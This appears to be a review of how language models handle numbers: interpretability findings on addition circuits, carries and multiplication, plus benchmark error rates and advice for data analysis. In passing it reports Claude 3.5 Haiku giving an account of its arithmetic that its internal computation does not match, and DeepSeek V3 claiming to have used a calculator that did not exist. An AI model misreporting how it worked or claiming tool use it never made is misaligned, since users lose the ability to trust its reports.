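|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | not possible | not tested |

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 8,000 pairs, while the models saw one example. Some models had not learned the task from that example. Llama 2 7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's right answer, but stopped doing so when given more examples. Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs raised the average score of the seven small models from 57.3% to 91.6%, so much of the gap comes from a lack of training in putting the comparison into words.

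In four of the seven small models, the probe judged close pairs far better than comparing their size estimates would allow, which suggests that these models had already made the comparison internally. Adding the probe's error to the fine-tuning objective raised the average further, to 94.8%, so better internal representations seem to produce better answers.

Units bring the same problem. Sasaki and colleagues describe the correct comparison of two quantities as a sum of logarithms:

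margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

Here *r* is the numeral and *s* the size of its unit. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the numerals contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and the second length is slightly larger. Across seven open models, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply near zero.

To find out why, they fitted simple formulas to the preferences of Qwen3-4B. When two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true margin accounted for only 2% of the variation in those preferences. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 76%. Changing the parts of an activation that encode the differences in numeral and unit also steered the answer more reliably than changing the parts that encode each length on a common scale. The models seem to combine the numeral and unit cues without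 properly converting the units, at least when they answer directly.

These errors cluster among quantities that are close in size, whereas the errors Levy and Geva found did not. A likely reason is that two whole numbers in the same notation can be compared digit by digit, while the digits of 5.7 × 10² and 580, or of 110 cm and 1.2 m, do not line up. The model must then rely on a less precise representation of size.

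Newer and larger models still show some of this weakness. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, wrote 3,600 word problems and restated their quantities as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or smaller units. Four recent open models, one of them in two compressed versions, solved 96.9 to 99.6% of the original problems, but solved every version of only 84.8 to 98.1% of them. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the most consistent. Fractions lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points.

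The worst case was Mistral Small 4, whose accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the problems used smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres. In 265 of its wrong answers, the digits were right but the size was off by an exact power of ten. A chemist can avoid most of these errors by converting every reading to one unit and one notation before pasting the table into a prompt.

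## How models add and multiply without writing steps

When a model answers 36 + 59 directly, it must do the addition in its layers. A computer uses its arithmetic logic unit (ALU), the part of the processor that adds any two numbers of a fixed length exactly. Every program that needs a sum uses the ALU. Researchers have found parts of trained models that are similarly used for many tasks, but none that is exact.

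Most of the search concerns the second step in each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information about both numbers to the last token of the prompt, and the MLPs there do most of the arithmetic. An MLP consists of thousands of units called neurons. Neuron *n* computes a strength *aₙ* from the incoming activation, then adds a fixed vector *vₙ*, multiplied by that strength, to the outgoing one:

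MLP output = *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + *a₃v₃* + …

Researchers can patch a single neuron's strength, as they do whole activations, or set it to zero.

### Adding by turning a dial

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in three mid-sized models places each number on several circles. They propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had described in very small networks. For example, on a circle with ten positions, 36 sits at position 6 and 59 at position 9. Moving 9 places on from 6 wraps around to position 5, which is the last digit of the sum.

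An activation contains the cosine and sine of each angle, so the network needs the cosine and sine of the total angle from those of its parts. Trigonometry supplies them:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°, leaving out whole turns. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59. The cosine of the total is therefore (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) = −1.00, and the sine comes to 0. That point is at 180°, where numbers ending in 5 belong. The other circles work the same way:

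| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Implication for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or close to it |

The largest circle alone could easily give 94 or 96 instead of 95. The smaller circles give the last digit, 5, so the model only has to place the total between 90 and 100, where 95 is the only number that ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models add this way because it tolerates imprecision.

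They traced the algorithm through the 28 layers of GPT-J:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads (units of attention that work in parallel within a layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

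The evidence for the helix of the sum is good. At some layers, patching in this helix at the last token restored the right answer better than patching in a PCA summary with three times as many dimensions. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums, with all other neurons held at their average strength. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, as expected from the helix.

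Step 3 is not fully explained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity, but they could not isolate the multiplication inside the model, and small networks can add angles in other ways. The helix of the sum has less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Lost carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because these were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the fault lies in step 4. Neurons that raise the score of 95 on the small circles also raise the scores of 85 and 105, which sit at the same points.

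### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which builds a "replacement model" by swapping the MLPs for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They can then graph the steps that lead to one answer. Each node in the graph is a feature that is active for a recognisable property, such as "ends in 9".

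For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then join to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. No step carries the 1, because the size estimate already takes the units into account.

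When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph matches that description. A scientist therefore cannot check a direct answer by asking the model how it got there.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This reuse resembles an ALU's. The graphs do not show how the model recognises that a column of times or a citation calls for addition, and each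 describes an approximation of the model on a single prompt.

### A bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent procedure. In their example, Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer, though no single neuron identifies it.

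The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each of the four basic operations. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule that a person would recognise. The researchers then disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. This suggests that each rule contributes to particular calculations, although the researchers compiled the list of rules by inspection, so it may reflect what people find easy to see.

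Missing rules did not cause Llama's errors, since prompts it got wrong had, on average, more neurons with matching rules than prompts it got right. Those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. Checkpoints saved while training Pythia-6.9B suggest that the model accumulates such rules gradually and uses them for most of its arithmetic from early in training.

A model's collection of rules might be tied to one way of writing a problem. Researchers tested this in 2026 by giving three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a compact set of neurons used in all three formats. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The model evidently uses the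 same neurons in each format, and it can fail on one wording because that wording produces the wrong activations in them.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more structure than a bag of rules would suggest. They looked for neurons whose strength depends on the digits in one column, and grouped them into circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They then ran a model on 347 + 231 (578), but set the neurons in the units circuit to the strengths they had on 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

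The swap did not always work so cleanly. The percentages of additions in which the answer changed in exactly the intended digit were:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

All three models treat a three-digit number as a single token, so the tokenizer did not impose this separation. But the circuits are large, and in Llama 3 8B they included about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which each column is independent of the others.

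### A shared adder

The closest thing to an ALU found so far is in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle with twelve positions and could have answered by moving around that circle.

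The researchers showed this by copying the relevant part of an activation from one prompt to another. Copying it from the question about August into an ordinary addition made the model answer 14. Copying it from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. They could also tell errors in addition from errors in converting the sum to a month. For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation contained the correct sum of 30 in 63% of trials, so the error in those trials was in the conversion.

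The addition takes place mainly in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Knocking them out cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while knocking out all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the vectors in each group add up to a point on that group's circle. Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives the example of 6 + 8 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The module separately computes remainders of 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5, and 4 on the circle for 10. Two neurons handle only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

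Llama's neurons can also multiply, because each one takes two readings of the activation and uses their product. In questions about months, days and hours, each reading depended on a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The trigonometric identity needs this kind of product, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. In plain sums, however, both readings in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the match with the identity is suggestive at best.

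There are other reasons for caution. To steer the model's answers, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete". They studied one model and numbers up to 100. When they copied the sum 14 into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

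These accounts partly overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to even sums as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of the period-2 circle. The accounts differ on how such neurons are organised. If the neurons form a bag of separate heuristics, knocking out one heuristic should mainly hurt the prompts it covers, as happened in Llama 3 8B. If they form a clock, neurons with the same period should jointly point to one correct position on a circle, as happened in Llama 3.1 8B.

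Both can be true of the same model. The 28 neurons look like an organised core for addition, but they are all in one layer, and Nikankin and colleagues found influential neurons in sixteen layers. Many of those neurons may refine the result or convert it into a token. They also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation serve no other operation, so an adder in layer 18 explains little about division. The answer 114 fits the digit circuits quite well, since circles with periods up to 100 represent 14 and 114 identically and some other part of the network must supply the hundreds.

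The strongest evidence for an ALU is therefore that models use shared neurons for addition across months, hours, word problems and code. However, most of the experiments use answers that fit in a single token, and longer numbers raise a difficulty that none of these mechanisms solves.

### Carries come from the wrong end

People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model writes its answer from left to right, so to write the first digit of 147 + 255, it must first compute whether the columns to the right will produce a carry.

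Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one column ahead for a carry. In this sum, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. A tens total of 8 or less never produces a carry and a total of 10 or more always does, but a total of 9 does so only if the units carry. The model has not taken the units into account, so it may write 3 as the first digit when the correct answer is 402.

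Probes tested what Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B represent when writing the hundreds digit of a sum. Both models write one digit per token. The probes recovered the tens digit of the answer far better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time at any layer. Both models did badly on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, and well on the others.

The overall accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. For random digits, 9 is the most common total, from 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the prediction should be 95%. The measurements are compatible with both figures.

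Adding more numbers makes the problem worse because the carries get larger. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, and for nine of the 37 possible totals of that column's digits, the carry out depends on the carry in. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the hundreds column receives either 2 or 3 depending on the units. In tests, accuracy fell steeply as the count rose from two numbers to eleven. This matters for data analysis because even a simple mean starts with a long sum.

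### Noise near the boundary

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual account. They propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. For the digit at position *p*,

Φₚ = *r*ₚ₊₁/10 + *r*ₚ₊₂/100 + *r*ₚ₊₃/1000 + …

where *r*ₚ₊₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, *r*ₚ₊₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. The model's estimate includes some random noise, with standard deviation σ, so it sometimes falls on the wrong side of a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

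P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers a lost carry and the second a spurious one. Wen and colleagues call this the noisy quantisation model.

In the chemist's five solubility readings, the tens digits total 23, the units 14 and the tenths 37. For the tens digit of the answer, Φ is 1.4 + 0.37 = 1.77, so the carry is 1 and the model should write 4, as in 247.7. If the third reading were 47.9 instead of 45.8, the sum would be 249.8 and Φ would be 1.98. With σ at 0.05, the chance of a spurious carry would rise from practically zero to about 34%. That carry would make the sum 259.8 and the mean 51.96 instead of 49.96. In general, the fractional part of Φ matches the remaining digits of the answer (here 0.98 for 9.8), so the risk of a wrong carry is greatest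 when the next digits are 9s or 0s.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare in between. The formula fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80 and σ of about 0.05. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction that separates one carry from the next, cases near a boundary changed their answer after a smaller push than cases far from one. Neither result shows where the noise comes from.

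In many of the failures, the right information was still present in the model. Probes on the last layer recovered the column total and an estimate of Φ, and Wen and colleagues raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6% by checking the model's digit against both. Accuracy reached 96.0% when this correction used the true carry, but only 90.5% when it used the true column total. This suggests that the carry is the main weakness and that adding up a single column is comparatively reliable.

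The two accounts make different predictions for a column that totals 10. In 143 + 261, a model that looks one column ahead can be sure of the carry into the hundreds. Under noisy quantisation, Φ is 1.04, which is close enough to 1 for noise to affect the carry. Noisy quantisation therefore predicts difficulty with columns that total 9 or 10, while the simpler rule predicts it only for 9. Baeumel and colleagues do not settle the matter, because their test sets group totals of 10 with higher ones. Wen and colleagues studied mainly models that write one digit per token. GPT-J, which wrote its two- and three-digit sums as single tokens, showed no sign of lost carries.

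### Multiplication goes wrong differently

Long multiplication ends in an addition, so noisy carries might explain its errors too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested this in October 2026 on 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. They gave five small open models only the problem, with room for only a short answer.

The noisy quantisation model did not fit the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers. Its best fit had an R² of −1.74, worse than predicting the same error rate everywhere. One likely reason is that carries vary far more in multiplication. In an addition of three numbers, Φ always stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the units column passes on 8, the tens column adds 81 + 81 = 162, and the carry into the next column is 17. The language model must also work out several partial products before it can add them,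 so errors in the products mix with errors in the carries.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. Of the 3,542 tens digits it got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity as the right digit (both odd or both even). Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine other digits share the right digit's parity. The effect was smaller in the units column, where 89.8% matched against a baseline of 79.1%. That baseline is higher because most products are even and the model favours even digits there. In the two leftmost columns of the longest products, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition, but there were few cases.

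Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more robustly than the exact digit. This would fit with a period-2 circle that survives when the period-10 circle becomes blurred, and the parity neurons in Llama show that a network can handle the two separately. But Bolton and colleagues examined only answers, so they have no direct evidence about the neurons. The pattern also varied between models:

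| Model | Products correct (%) | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Gemma and Llama may have been too inaccurate to show the parity pattern. But accuracy alone does not explain how often a model preserves parity, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one and preserved parity less often. The pattern is a clue to how one family of models multiplies, and it is too early to say that it holds for models in general.

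Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were still close to the right ones, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. For 47 × 83 = 3,901, a typical wrong answer might be 3,941, which is off by about 1%.

### Approximate and exact use

An answer within about 1% is good enough for many purposes. A scientist could use a model's direct answer to catch a misplaced decimal point, or to judge whether a result is plausible before running the full analysis. If models handle an answer's rough size and last digits separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, that would explain why their estimates can be good even when the exact answer is wrong.

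However, an average error of 1.1% does not guarantee that any one answer is accurate. If a model loses the carry in 147 + 255 and writes 302, the error is 25%. Carry errors are largest in the leftmost columns, and the model has to write those digits before the ones that determine the carry.

Wrong answers pass the usual quick checks, which is a problem when the result must be exact. The incorrect product 3,941 has the right length, first two digits and last digit. The activations give only a limited warning, though more than the answer itself does. A probe that Wen and colleagues trained to tell correct digits from wrong ones succeeded 82% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%.

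Given the mechanisms above, there is no reason to expect that size alone will make a model exact. Anyone who needs an exact total should have the model write out the sum column by column from right to left, so that each carry is in the text before the digit that depends on it, or use a program instead.

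## How often models miscalculate

As the mechanisms above suggest, tests of complete models confirm that errors become more common as numbers get longer, and that they cluster where a carry is hard to determine. But error rates vary so widely that a score means little without the model's name, the length of the numbers and how much written reasoning the model could do.

### Long addition

"AI-rithmetic", by Bie and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the errors. The study tested models from 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers, with 100 pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. Each model was asked for just the sum. The seven configurations were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. Some of these models can reason in hidden text, so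 not every reply was strictly a direct answer. The grading was lenient, so a reply that gave the right sum and then a wrong one still passed.

Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues traced 17,971 wrong answers to two kinds of mistake, so at least a quarter of the 70,000 answers were wrong. Few measurements have 20 digits, so the kinds of mistake matter more to a scientist than the overall error rate.

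In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random wrong answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

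A close carry is a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. A close-carry error is carrying a 1 from a total of 9 or failing to carry from a total of 10. In 147 + 255, the tens column totals 10, so answering 302 instead of 402 is a close-carry error. Mistakes at other column totals were much rarer. Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates each carry with some noise and then rounds, which would produce this pattern.

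| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries (%) | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 | 1 place |

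Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

The usual shifts match the size of the tokens, which suggests that the models misalign digits by a whole token. GPT-5's accuracy also rose and fell with the length of the number, peaking at multiples of three. A 75-digit number splits into 25 full three-digit tokens, but a 76-digit number leaves one digit over, and GPT-5 seems to make more mistakes when such a short token is present. Models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens may help a model keep digits aligned as long as they are all the same length.

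A model's errors on close carries were roughly independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independence means it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. A model with *p* = 2% would get them all right 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts matched the formula fairly well, with the closest match for Gemma 3. Several models did better than the formula predicts on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

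Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only configuration with accuracy close to 100%. It usually wrote a short Python script but still made some errors.

### Newer models

All these models are now more than a year old. In August 2026, Ni published results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook, a 2024 benchmark of small tasks such as adding, comparing, rounding and converting numbers. The tasks use whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The percentages of exactly right answers were:

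| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, lowest thinking setting | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, highest thinking setting | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but it also raised the average number of tokens per request from 293 to 6,247, about 21 times as many. On shorter numbers the score fell by 6 points, which Ni attributes to overthinking. Using extended reasoning for thousands of short calculations would therefore cost more and reduce accuracy.

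These percentages could be well off. When Ni tested the models on school word problems with altered numbers, Gemini 3 scored 26.4% at its lowest setting, and 10.5% on a version with an extra clause. Yet Ni puts leading models above 95% on the original problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the extra clause (85.5%) than without it (75.7%), although the clause should make the problems harder. A fault in extracting or marking the answers seems likelier than a real collapse, and the same fault could have affected the Number Cookbook scores. The reference list also contains a leftover instruction to check who wrote another benchmark. The broad pattern is still credible, because other tests also find that long numbers are harder and that written reasoning helps.

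Later models do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems to compare them with a system designed to calculate exactly. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right, and their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. As with any commercial model, unseen tool use could have inflated these scores.

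GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as its right ones, so nothing about them would alert a user. Five models with downloadable weights got between 149 and 199 right and failed mostly by running out of tokens, which is easy to notice because the reply breaks off.

Written reasoning can make a model less accurate. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of the 220 problems without it and only 3 with it. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so writing out steps helps only if the model can carry out most of them correctly.

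### Multiplication

An informal web test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), gives models five tries at each of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite 10. A year earlier, no model had solved the hardest problem, but that comparison is unreliable because the program that produced the original answer key had rounded the 18-digit product.

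Seven problems are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that solves only two-thirds of such problems would still get all seven right about one time in 17. The numbers are also unusual, since every problem after 12 × 12 uses runs of consecutive digits. The hardest product is a well-known curiosity that may appear in training text, so a model could recall the answer without calculating it. In the 2025 round, DeepSeek V3's output included a claim that the results had been checked with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist, so such a claim is not evidence that a model used a calculator.

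Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a much larger test with 10,000 products. They measured the difficulty of each by its arithmetic load, which is the number of digits in both factors multiplied by the number of those digits that are not zero. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve for each model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × load))

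For GPT-5.4 with typed digits, β₀ is 11.08 and β₁ is −0.161. The fitted curves imply the following percentages of correct answers for numbers without zeros:

| Model | 3 × 3 digits (load 36) | 4 × 4 digits (load 64) | 5 × 5 digits (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 18 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 68 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98 | 67 | 3 |

The curves are approximate, but accuracy drops steeply in every case. GPT-5.4 goes from near-perfect to almost always wrong when each factor has two more digits.

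Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, the load of two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on problems that they finished in minutes, so much of its advantage probably comes from written reasoning. This would also explain why GPT-5.4 Mini scored 30 out of 35 in the web test, where most of the products are harder than the ones GPT-5.4 failed here.

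Training a model to follow one textbook method did not help. Balter and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples of a single method, such as column multiplication or rounding and correcting. Over 432 comparisons with the smaller model, the training corrected one wrong answer and made 113 right answers wrong. With the larger model, it corrected 4 and made 117 wrong. The recurring error was a missing partial product, as if the model had multiplied by 30 but not by 6 when multiplying by 36.

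### Number formats and scripts

Numbers in data files often appear in formats that are rare in English text. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how such formats affect models' accuracy by writing 336 calculations in 20 less common scripts and, separately, in six conventions for commas, points and spaces. Their main results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, without tools or prompts to reason in writing.

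In unfamiliar scripts, accuracy fell by 66 to 87% on average. Failure to read the digits explains only part of the drop, because the models could convert most scripts into ordinary digits, with average scores between 77 and 92%. The most effective prompt listed the ordinary digit for each unfamiliar one, while naming the script did not help.

Punctuation mattered less as long as the models could answer in any format. Most then handled unfamiliar punctuation nearly as well as plain digits. The losses were larger when the answer had to follow the format of the question:

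- **922,436.38**, the American and British convention, gave the best results.
- **922.436,38**, common in continental Europe and Latin America, gave the worst. With the length of the numbers, the operation and the number of tokens held constant, the odds of a right answer were about a tenth of those for the American convention.
- **922 436,38**, with a thin space as in France, came second to last.

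Reddy and colleagues suggest that groups of digits separated by full stops appear in training text mostly as internet addresses, which people don't add together. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, while a description of the format barely helped.

Accuracy was also lower when numbers took more tokens per digit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four models that reads one digit per token, did badly with every kind of punctuation. Commas, which helped the 2023 GPT models add, can therefore hurt a different model. A chemist whose instrument exports 45,8 instead of 45.8 should convert the column before pasting it into a model. The risk is greatest with three decimal places, because reading 1.234 as a European whole number makes it 1,000 times too large.

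### Long lists and images

Data analysis more often involves many short numbers than a few long ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, built a benchmark called NumericBench from lists of numbers, stock prices and weather records. The tables are long, about 27,000 tokens on average for stocks and weather. Typical questions ask for the date when a price first reached 61.76 yuan, or the average temperature on occasions when humidity exceeded 78.56%. Each question has eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-4o's scores, in per cent, were:

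| Task | Number lists | Stock tables | Weather tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 41.7 | 37.5 | 15.4 |
| Comparing values | 30.6 | 33.0 | 64.2 |
| Summarising values | 11.6 | 17.4 | 16.5 |

Three undergraduates answered all of these questions correctly. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on summaries, which require using many values at once. Longer tables generally lowered accuracy, as did columns irrelevant to the question, so it may help to delete columns that an analysis doesn't need.

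These results are from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. On number-list questions from the same benchmark, Ni reports scores of 98.3% for GPT-5.4, 66 to 69% for Gemini 3 and 33.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubts about Ni's scoring apply here too, so the safest conclusion is that at least one newer model has largely overcome the problem, though performance may still differ sharply between models that seem equally capable in conversation.

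Numbers also reach models as screenshots and photographs. Balter and colleagues presented the same products as typed text, as images and, for some models, as speech. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so most of their wrong answers came from the multiplication. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, the form made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did worse with images, as shown by the load at which their accuracy fell to 50%:

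| Model | Typed digits | Digits in an image | Number words in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 50.8 |

The images were clean computer renderings of a single problem. Balter and colleagues did not test scans, handwriting or spreadsheet screenshots, where misreading is more likely.

### Everyday calculations

Most people who ask a chatbot to calculate something do so in words, so the model must choose a formula as well as apply it. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested this with 500 questions on subjects such as finance, physics, health and statistics, using the chat interfaces of five models available in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

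The test comes from Omni Calculator, a company that runs a website of calculators and so has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the website's displayed result to the last digit. One question asked for the body mass index of a woman who weighs 180 pounds and is 5 feet 3 inches tall. Gemini gave 31.8 instead of 31.9 and was marked wrong. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7% of all errors. Counting those answers as correct would have raised the average score from 54% to about 70%.

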